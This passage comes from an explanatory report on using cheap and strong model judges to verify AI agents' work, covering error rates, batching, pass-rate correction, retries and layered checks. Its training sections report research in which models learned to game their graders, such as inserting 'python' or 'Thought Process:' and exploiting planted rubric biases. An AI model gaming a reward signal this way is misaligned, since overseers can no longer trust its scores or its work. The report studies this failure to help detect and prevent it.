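| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

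The Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed tasks, while the earlier verifiers with their original models accepted 22% to 60%. Part of this difference comes from using GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. On the researchers' own labels, switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failed tasks it accepted from 45% to 10%. The new design accounts for only the remaining nine-point drop, to 1%.

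The stronger model reduced false passes partly by being stricter, since WebVoyager's false-fail rate rose from 24% to 44%. On the same labels, the stronger model raised WebVoyager's balanced accuracy from about 66 to 73 but lowered WebJudge's from about 73 to 68. The Universal Verifier reached about 84. Across both sets of labels, it beat the upgraded older verifiers by about 4 to 16 points. Its design therefore helps, even though the stronger model produced much of the drop in false passes.

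It is unclear how much of that comes from selecting evidence, because the design also includes better rubrics, a check of the agent's claims with and without screenshots, and a search for side effects. Rosset and colleagues estimate that the rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people during development. They also refined the system on their own 140 attempts, so the 8% on the outside labels is a better guide to new tasks than the 1%.

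A similar method could work for text. A first pass would mark the parts of a trajectory that matter to each criterion, and the verifier would then judge from those excerpts. This would be least reliable for criteria that prohibit something, such as revealing a password. If the first pass missed the one message containing the password, the verifier would find no violation and pass the agent.

### Choosing and testing a batch size

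For finished documents, five to ten criteria per call is a sensible starting point because it already removes 80% to 90% of the repeated reading. For trajectories, it is safer to start with separate calls and use caching to lower the cost.

A team can then test larger batches on its own agent's work. Using outputs with trusted labels, it should run the same criteria one at a time, in small groups and all together. It should also run the separate calls twice. If 3% of the verdicts change between two identical runs, a 3% change after batching could be ordinary variation between runs. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly repeated the whole-rubric calls on a tenth of their material in the study of decision models.

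The number of fails in the test matters more than the total number of criteria for detecting a change in the false-pass rate. Suppose batching raises that rate from 10% to 15%, adding two new false passes for each one it removes. With 300 fails, batching would add 30 false passes and remove 15. The net increase of 15 is about 2.2 times its standard error (the square root of 45, or 6.7), just enough to distinguish it from chance. With 29 fails, as in the RuVerBench coding sample, the net increase would be one or two verdicts, too few to distinguish from chance. The fails should also come from many different outputs.

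Some additional checks can show why a larger batch does worse:

- **Missing verdicts:** Count missing or repeated identifiers, and send those criteria again instead of guessing.
- **Order:** Shuffle the criteria and judge them again. If verdicts change with their position, the model may be losing track or following its earlier answers.
- **Reasoning:** Compare the number of output tokens per criterion. If it falls sharply as the batch grows, a higher reasoning setting may help, at a higher cost.
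- **Type of criterion:** Look at the errors by category. A team may be able to batch simple facts and keep separate calls for rules that require reading the whole record.

The result applies only to the model the team tested. Batching had opposite effects on DeepSeek and Haiku in the legal study, and on RuVerBench's reports it slightly helped Qwen but hurt most of the other models.

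## How do errors on single criteria affect task verdicts, benchmark scores and training?

The error rates so far are for single criteria, but a client or a benchmark needs a verdict on the whole task. How much the errors affect that verdict depends on how the grading program combines the verdicts on each criterion.

### All-pass grading

Suppose a memo really does meet all 59 criteria in its rubric, and the verifier's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one criterion makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. Under all-pass grading, the verifier accepts the memo only if it gets all 59 verdicts right:

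chance of accepting a correct output = (1 − false-fail rate)^59

With a false-fail rate of 1% per criterion, a correct memo passes 55% of the time. DeepSeek's implied rate in the legal study is 3.3% if Opus failed 10% of the criteria, and at that rate a correct memo passes 14% of the time. To accept 90% of correct memos, a verifier would need a false-fail rate below 0.18%.

An output with m real failures gets through only if the verifier misses all of them and wrongly fails nothing else:

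chance of accepting a flawed output = (false-pass rate)^m × (1 − false-fail rate)^(59 − m)

A verifier with DeepSeek's false-pass rate of 10.7% and a false-fail rate of 1% accepts 6% of memos that fail one criterion, 0.6% of those that fail two and 0.07% of those that fail three. Most wrongly accepted memos are therefore near misses.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 250 are correct, 200 have one failure, 150 have two, 100 have three and 300 have more. The table shows what a verifier with a 10.7% false-pass rate would accept.

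| False-fail rate | Correct outputs accepted | Flawed outputs accepted | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 23 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 138 | 13 | 8.6% |
| 3.3% | 35 | 3 | 8.8% |

In every row, about 92% of the wrongly accepted outputs fail exactly one criterion. A single failure can still be serious, since the failed criterion could be the Pinnacle licence.

The flawed share barely changes because false fails remove correct and nearly correct outputs at almost the same rate. A company that delivers only accepted work would mostly lose good work to a strict verifier, and its customers would see about the same proportion of flawed documents. The false-fail rate would have a larger effect on benchmark scores. This agent completes 25% of its tasks, but its score would be 27%, 15% or 4%, depending on that rate.

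### Weighted scores

The main alternative is to add up the criteria the output meets, giving important ones more weight. Tkachenko and colleagues, for example, give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1, then divide the total by the highest possible score. Wrongly marking a minor criterion as unmet then takes a fraction of a point off the score instead of failing the whole task.

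False passes and false fails also partly cancel in such a score. With equal weights, the expected result is:

reported score = true score × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true score) × false-pass rate

If a verifier wrongly passes 10.7% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 3.3% of met ones, an output that meets 80% of its criteria scores 79.5% on average, because false fails subtract 2.6 points and false passes add 2.1. The errors cancel less for a strong agent, which has fewer unmet criteria for the verifier to wrongly pass, so a true score of 96% becomes 93.3%. That change is still small compared with the change under all-pass grading. When Looram and colleagues replaced their large jury with the small one, 70% to 87% of task scores stayed the same.

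The cancelling only helps someone who wants an average, since an accurate total can still hide a missed Pinnacle restriction.

### Failures come in clusters

If failures were independent, an agent that meets 96.3% of its criteria would complete 0.963^59, or 11%, of tasks with 59 criteria each. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on Vals AI's November board, completed 27.1%. The next table shows the same comparison for other models. Its last two rows come from the July test by Artificial Analysis, which used different agent software and a different judge.

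| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed if failures were independent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 11% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 2% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% |

Every model does better than it would if its failures were independent, because they are concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. Gemini 4 Argon fails about 2.2 criteria per task on average but none on 27% of tasks, so it averages about three on the rest.

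There are several likely causes. An agent that overlooks one legal issue fails every criterion about it, and each issue in the Crestview rubric has four to nine criteria. An agent that saves no file fails the whole rubric. Some tasks are also harder than others.

The share of tasks an agent completes also depends on rubric length. If an agent has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete 32% of tasks with 30 criteria and 3% of tasks with 90. It would complete 18% of an even mix of the two, compared with 10% if every task had 60 criteria. Differences in rubric length might help explain why models complete the most tasks in energy and natural resources (30.5% on average), although they meet more criteria in intellectual property and corporate mergers.

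Clustering also means that a model can meet more criteria than another but complete fewer tasks. Wonder Full met 96.1% of criteria and completed 23.3% of tasks, while Muse Ember met 95.5% and completed 25.0%. But they differ by only two completed tasks out of 120. A completion rate near 27% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance.

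The judges' errors must also be rarer or more clustered than in the simple calculation. Vals AI has each judge decide separately whether a task is complete and averages the two completion rates, so a task that only one judge passes counts as half. If each judge wrongly failed 3.3% of the criteria an agent met, and these errors were independent, even a perfect agent would score about 14%, half the leader's score.

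Badly written criteria are one source of clustered errors, because they fail the same task for every agent. The extreme case is the 17 unsolvable criteria that Harvey removed from the private test tasks. They were only about 0.2% of the roughly 7,000 criteria, but each made its task impossible to complete without a false pass. If they were in 17 different tasks, a perfect agent with a perfect judge could have completed at most 86% of the benchmark. Rerunning the judge would not have helped, because its verdict on those criteria was correct.

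### Correcting a pass rate for the verifier's errors

If a team knows how often its verifier errs, it can estimate the true pass rate from the reported one. The usual formula comes from the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

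*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model judges. The team estimates the two error rates from a sample with trusted labels, then reports a confidence interval that also reflects the uncertainty in those estimates.

A verifier with a 1% false-fail rate on single criteria accepts 15.1% of the invented agent's outputs. On whole tasks, it accepts 1.7% of the flawed outputs and rejects 44.7% of the correct ones. The formula therefore gives (0.151 − 0.017) / (1 − 0.017 − 0.447) = 25%, which is the true share of correct outputs.

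The error rates must describe the same kind of verdict as the pass rate. Putting the criterion-level rates, 10.7% and 1%, into the formula for this agent's task pass rate gives 5%, far from the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitors customer-service agents, describes a similar mismatch. The judge caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns, which suggests that the true failure rate is three to six times the reported one. The paper offers that multiple only as an illustration, because the reported rate counts conversation turns rather than patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, the formula can't be used to estimate how common failures are, and only human labels can show it.

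Even with the right kind of error rates, the corrected pass rate can be very uncertain. A team that labels 100 of the invented agent's outputs will find about 25 correct. If the verifier rejects 11 of those 25, a simple 95% interval for its false-fail rate on tasks runs from about 25% to 64%, and the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 18% to 39%.

The denominator of the formula, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, measures how well the verifier separates good work from bad. When it is small, the correction can mislead, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. A judge of biology answers scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the worse model appear confidently ahead. In simulations with a weak judge, the corrected comparison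 was less accurate than the raw one when the judge's error rates differed enough between the two models.

Fiedler got steadier results from PPI++. The team labels some of each model's outputs by hand and calculates the pass rate in that sample. It then adjusts the rate according to whether the judge passes a larger or smaller share of the remaining outputs than of the sample. When the judge is poor, the estimate depends mostly on the hand labels, but each model needs its own labels.

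### Choosing among many attempts

Teams also use verifiers to pick out good outputs. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are good, and the verifier accepts all of these and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 100 good and 45 bad, so 31% of the accepted outputs are bad. With the same verifier, that share would be 5% if half of the agent's outputs were good, and 83% if only 1% were.

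Many systems let the agent try again until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the result when the attempts at a task are independent:

chance of delivering a correct output = (share of accepted outputs that are correct) × (chance that the verifier accepts at least one)

In the example, 69% of accepted outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 14.5% of all attempts.

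| Attempts allowed | Delivers a correct output | Delivers a wrong output | Delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

More attempts replace empty results with correct and wrong ones in the same ratio, so no amount of retrying gets the agent past 69%.

The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which makes retrying look better than it is. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, succeeds in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the model's success rate on each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. On a task that the agent can't solve, a verifier that accepts 5% of bad outputs has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 attempts. The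 easy tasks finish early, so the extra attempts go to the hard ones, where most accepted outputs are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero if the penalty was high enough.

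Iyengar repeated part of this analysis and found that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with the earlier result because a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, and the tests accept every correct program, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. But a team that upgrades its agent can't assume the verifier's old false-pass rate still holds.

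Retrying also favours mistakes that the verifier misses. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. An agent that keeps trying will eventually produce such an answer, and a second judge will often accept it too.

A strict verifier can lower the success rate when an agent gets only one attempt. On a set of software bugs, Iyengar found that discarding fixes that a judge rated below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rated some correct fixes below that threshold and the agent could not try again.

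### Training with random errors

In reinforcement learning, the model also attempts each task many times, but it changes as a result, so an error's effect depends on whether the model can learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that this matters more than how often the error occurs.

Suppose the verifier's errors are random and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average reward for a good answer then exceeds that for a bad one by 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate, which is also the denominator of the correction formula. Because training compares attempts at the same task, a smaller difference mostly means slower learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards.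 Another model's training collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies.

All-pass grading gives a much weaker training signal than a reward based on the share of criteria met. If a judge wrongly passes 10.7% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 3.3% of met ones, then on a task with 59 independent criteria, a perfect output earns the all-pass reward 14% of the time and an output with one failure earns it 1.5% of the time. The average rewards differ by only 0.12, compared with 1 if the judge made no errors. The share-based reward keeps 86% of the true difference on average, but errors on the other 58 criteria can still hide an improvement on one, which is why Harvey regrades near-tied attempts.

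### Training with errors the model can exploit

A false pass triggered by something in the output is more dangerous than one that occurs at random. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary outputs. This error adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false-pass rate that a team measures before training. But once an attempt happens to use the phrase and earns a high score, training makes the phrase more common, and it may eventually appear in every output.

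Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test of this kind on arithmetic problems. Researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing a different phrase only half the time, the model did not learn to use that phrase. In another study, phrases that introduce reasoning easily fooled the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

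Most of these studies involve mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the exact numbers may not apply to legal agents. But the problem also occurs with agents. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI assistants, reports that an agent learned to exploit the benchmark's model judge during training, and the judge had to be changed.

Rubrics don't prevent this either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi introduced eight known biases into a rubric judge to see whether models would find them. They report that the models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

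### A weak and a strong rubric judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for choosing a cheap judge, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Each judge checked the whole rubric in one call. Three frontier models not used in training provided the reference verdicts.

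Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 4.8% and 5.5%. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the model's newly earned credits all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
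| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rising share of wrong credits doesn't by itself prove that the model got better at fooling the judge. The model may have run out of real improvements, leaving ordinary judging errors to account for more of its new credits. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. The wrong credits also rose with larger Qwen models. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

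The open-weight judge was better here, so cheap verification does not have to mean a weak judge. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Both gave credit for partly met criteria and for answers that were merely on the right subject, as DeepSeek did in the legal study. They also gave credit for points that an answer only implied.

A better judge did not stop training from exploiting the rubric itself, and even a perfect verifier would not have. Frontier judges given the rubric preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only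 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

### Training on legal work

Harvey has trained two models on LAB-style tasks with cheaper judges. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes how Harvey and Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, improved the open-weight GLM-5.1. They first compared possible judges with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on more than 2,500 criteria. When those two models agreed, GPT-5 Mini gave the same verdict more than 97% of the time, so the companies chose it as the grader. That figure leaves out the criteria on which the frontier models disagreed, which were probably the hardest, and Harvey gives no false-pass rate.

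On 180 test tasks, training raised the share of criteria met from 85.3% to 91.3% and the share of tasks completed from 5.9% to 12.6%, or from about 11 tasks to 23. Some of the improvement is clearly real. For instance, 185 criteria changed from fail to pass because the trained agent reliably saved its document. But GPT-5 Mini also graded the final test, so the test score would have risen even if the agent had learned to exploit the grader. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* reports that each evaluation averaged three rounds of grading, but averaging would not remove consistent errors.

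The evidence for Tenet is stronger because its gains carried over to other benchmarks. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, training with Kimi 2.6 as the judge raised the completion rate on LAB's private tasks by nine points, almost doubling it. Tenet also beat its base model, Kimi K3, on the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, where a Google model was the judge. Some of that gain came from Harvey's agent software, which alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%. Harvey also gave a small reward for concise documents, which may limit the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

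In the medical test by Tkachenko and colleagues, three judges graded the same answers. This is a more direct check because one of the judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was also used to train the model. The model also scored higher than a rival trained with different rubrics when the other two judges graded them, but Flash-Lite gave it the highest score of the three. Flash-Lite may be a lenient grader, or the model may have learned to write answers that Flash-Lite in particular scores highly. Having all three judges grade answers from before the training would help to distinguish these explanations.

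A team can run a similar check during training by having a judge from another company regrade a small sample every few dozen steps. If the training score keeps rising and the second judge's score does not, the model is probably exploiting the first judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. People should label some of those outputs, in case the two judges make the same mistakes.

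## How can cheap and expensive checks be combined?

A team can check some criteria with code, give the rest to a cheap model, and pay for a stronger model or a person only where a second check is likely to change the result. Different arrangements remove different errors. The most obvious one, sending failed criteria to a stronger judge, removes no false passes because the criteria that passed aren't checked again.

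### Checks by code

A check written in code costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same verdict on the same input. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how much a very simple rule can add to a model judge. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop and can change their records in a database. Some customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify, and the agent should then leave the database unchanged.

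Im ran 2,160 conversations and, with a colleague, labelled 120 of them. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a forbidden change. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up. It repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, so it was not guessing. The rule used no model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had happened. The table shows the results when the judges could read the full conversations.

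| Check | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy document | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

When given the policy, the stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the good work.

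The rule's perfect score in the first column follows from the definitions, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, which is the condition the rule tests. The rule did much worse on the wider question of whether the agent was right to change the database as it did. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators said no. In 25 of those 29, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. A model judge still has to look for such errors. Someone must also specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change.

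Other rules also miss some types of fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An additional rule, which required the agent to follow a set sequence of steps, caught all 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that another checker had passed, probably because those agents had reached the right result through different steps.

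Code can check fewer facts in legal memos, but it can still identify some failures. If the agent saved no file, every criterion fails and no model needs to read anything. If the memo never mentions Pinnacle, the Pinnacle criterion fails too. A memo that does mention Pinnacle may still fail that criterion, so the judge must read it. These checks remove some false passes at no cost, though a misspelt name could cause a false fail.

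Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI training, turns rubric criteria into small programs wherever it can. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programs and a model judge agreed on 99.5% of the criteria that the judge had passed. The programs therefore rarely reject what the judge accepts, but this figure doesn't measure whether they catch failures. The programs were more consistent than the judge, which gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

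A second experiment tested whether such programs catch failures, and they did poorly. Coding models wrote 603 programs, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answers. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks, and none of the documents failed. In 25 cases the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13, a program detected the error, but the overall score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it was a weighted average.

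All-pass grading would have rejected those 13 documents but still accepted the other 25. Shi and colleagues recommend making the most important facts strict pass/fail conditions and testing every new program on a deliberately damaged document. The same test works for a model judge. A team could change "non-exclusive" to "exclusive" in a good Crestview memo and see whether the verdict on the Pinnacle criterion changes.

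A cheap check can also do harm if it is given too little information. Im had GPT-4.1 mini approve or reject each database change before the agent made it, based on a summary that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that status, and the system then blocked the change. Overall, these checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

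### Rechecking the fails

After code has checked what it can, the next cheapest option is to have an inexpensive model judge the rest and a stronger one recheck some of its verdicts. DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rates in the legal study illustrate the effect. Suppose Claude Opus 4.7, again the reference, would fail 100 of 1,000 criteria. With one criterion per call, DeepSeek wrongly passes 10.7% of those 100, or about 11. At the 3.3% false-fail rate inferred earlier for this base rate, it wrongly fails about 30 of the other 900. In total, it fails about 119 criteria and passes about 881.

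At the costs reconstructed earlier, DeepSeek charges $5.30 for the 1,000 verdicts and Opus 9.6 cents for each one it rechecks.

| Arrangement | Total cost | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | $5 | 11 | 30 |
| Opus rechecks DeepSeek's fails | $17 | 11 | 0 |
| Opus rechecks DeepSeek's passes | $90 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus judges everything | $96 | 0 | 0 |

Having Opus recheck the fails costs about $11 and removes every false fail, but it leaves the 11 false passes in place. Trivedy and colleagues correctly note that failed criteria can go to further review, but that review can't catch false passes, the errors that worried them most. Having Opus recheck the passes instead would catch them, at a cost of about $85. For another $6, Opus could judge everything and remove the false fails too.

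These figures assume full price for every Opus call. In the earlier example, which used a slightly shorter memo, caching cut the cost of separate Opus calls to $13 per 1,000 criteria. By turning on caching, a team could therefore have Opus judge every criterion for less than the two-stage arrangement costs without caching. Caching would also reduce the cost of rechecks in the two-stage arrangement. A 59-criterion memo has about seven fails to recheck, and if Opus reads the memo at full price once and from the cache after that, the rechecks cost about $3 per 1,000 criteria instead of $11.

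The table also assumes that Opus is always right. In practice, Opus will sometimes overturn a correct fail from DeepSeek, and each such mistake adds a false pass.

Removing false fails also lets through more flawed memos, because a false fail on one criterion often blocks a memo that has a real problem elsewhere. For the hypothetical agent's 1,000 outputs in the last section, Opus's rechecks would raise the number of correct memos accepted from 35 to 250 and the number of flawed memos accepted from 3 to 23.

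### Finding the false passes

Under all-pass grading there is a cheaper way to remove the false passes, because a memo that fails one criterion fails as a whole. The program can work in this order:

1. DeepSeek judges every criterion.
2. Opus rechecks the fails in each memo and stops as soon as it confirms one, since that memo has failed.
3. If Opus confirms none, it also rechecks the criteria that DeepSeek passed.

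Of the same 1,000 memos, only about 273 reach the last step. Opus gives about 17,000 verdicts instead of 59,000, and the whole check costs about $2,000 instead of $5,700. The task verdicts are the same as if Opus had judged everything, because a memo is accepted only if Opus passes it on all criteria and rejected only if Opus fails it on at least one. The saving shrinks as the agent improves, since more memos reach the last step. The method also leaves most of the rejected memos without a full set of reliable verdicts, so it doesn't suit a training reward based on the share of criteria met.

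A random audit of the passes costs even less. Opus could recheck 50 of them for under $5. About 1.2% of DeepSeek's passes are wrong in the example, so more than half of such audits would find no errors. Their main use is to track whether the error rate is rising over many rounds, rather than to remove errors. People should do some of the auditing, since Opus can't find the errors it shares with DeepSeek. Human labels cost $10 per criterion in RuVerBench, so having people check 50 passes would cost $500 at that rate.

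Rechecking the most important passes makes better use of a small budget. If a tenth of the criteria are critical, and the Pinnacle criterion might be one of them, Opus can recheck all of DeepSeek's passes on those for about $8.50 per 1,000 criteria. This removes only one or two of the 11 false passes, but they are the ones most likely to cost the client money.

A team could instead recheck the passes that the cheap judge is least sure about. If the least confident tenth contained half the false passes, the same $8.50 would remove five or six. The actual number depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured this for judges comparing two chatbot answers. Their score is the probability that a correct verdict carries higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers asked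 each judge how confident it was, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.51 and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, 0.49.

Imitating a group of human raters gave better results. The judge is given a few examples of one person's past preferences and predicts that person's choice, then does the same for four other people. Its confidence is high when the five predictions agree. This raised the scores to 0.72 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.63 for the two weaker models, but it takes five calls for each verdict. Newer models may estimate their own reliability better, so a team should test a judge's confidence on its own material before relying on it.

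### Asking the same judge several times

A judge that reasons before answering can reach a different verdict on the same criterion when run again. Taking the majority of several verdicts removes some of this randomness and reduces both kinds of error. Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fifth of RuVerBench. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy each judge gained over a single vote on coding trajectories.

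| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came with the first three to five votes. On research reports no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

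Taking three votes from DeepSeek could be good value. With one vote it scored 81.3 on the full set of trajectories, so a gain of 3.3 points would bring it close to Opus 4.7's 85.0. Reading each trajectory three times would cost about $21 per 1,000 criteria at DeepSeek's original price, compared with $247 for a single reading by Opus, before caching. The comparison is rough because the 3.3-point gain comes from a smaller sample.

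GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes, and Peng and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. If p is the chance that one call gives the right verdict on a criterion, and the calls are independent, the chance that a majority of k votes is right is the sum, over every j greater than k/2, of

(number of ways to choose j votes out of k) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

When each vote has a 90% chance of being right, the majority of three votes is right 97% of the time and the majority of five 99%. When each vote has a 40% chance, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time and the majority of nine 27%. Voting therefore makes the judge's usual verdict on each criterion more likely, whether or not that verdict is correct.

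GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the trajectory criteria. On these, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and the majority of five votes was right 4.4% of the time. The majority of nine votes could never be right, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to decide which criteria the model usually got wrong.

Voting is therefore a poor way to correct partial satisfaction, where a judge passes work that meets only part of a criterion. If DeepSeek usually passes a memo that discusses exclusivity but doesn't fully meet the criterion, taking the majority of five runs makes a false pass more likely than a single run does.

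### Two judges from different companies

A second model is more likely than a rerun of the first to catch a mistake that the first makes consistently. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on trajectories. They do not define the overlap, but it is probably the share of a pair's combined errors that both judges made. In that case, a second judge would repeat about 28% of the first judge's errors on reports and 34% on trajectories, and get the rest right.

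This is still more overlap than chance would produce. If two judges each got 8% of criteria wrong independently, their errors would overlap by about 4%. Multiplying the judges' error rates would therefore make a pair look much safer than it is.

How much a pair of judges helps also depends on how the program combines their verdicts. Suppose each judge has a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 5%, and shares 28% of its errors with the other.

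| Rule | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 5% |
| Pass only if both judges pass | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Pass if either judge passes | 17.2% | 1.4% |

When Opus rechecks the criteria that DeepSeek failed, a criterion passes if either model passes it. When Opus rechecks the ones DeepSeek passed, a criterion passes only if both models pass it.

Requiring both judges to pass each criterion removes most of the false passes, but it is hard to combine with all-pass grading. At a false-fail rate of 8.6%, a correct memo with 59 criteria would pass about once in 200 attempts if the errors were independent. Treating a disagreement as unresolved and sending it to a third judge or a person works better. With 1,000 criteria and a 10% base rate, the two judges would disagree on about 79. If the third check were always right, about three false passes and 13 false fails would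 remain, all on criteria where both judges made the same mistake.

Benchmarks often average the judges' verdicts instead. Version 1.1 of the LAB leaderboard by Artificial Analysis scores each task by the share of judges that passed it on every criterion, and gives zero for any material hallucination. If one of two judges wrongly accepts a memo, the memo gets half a point. Over many tasks, the errors of a strict judge and a lenient one can cancel out, which is useful for a leaderboard. But if both judges are lenient, the average is too high, and a law firm can't use a score of half a point to decide whether to send a memo.

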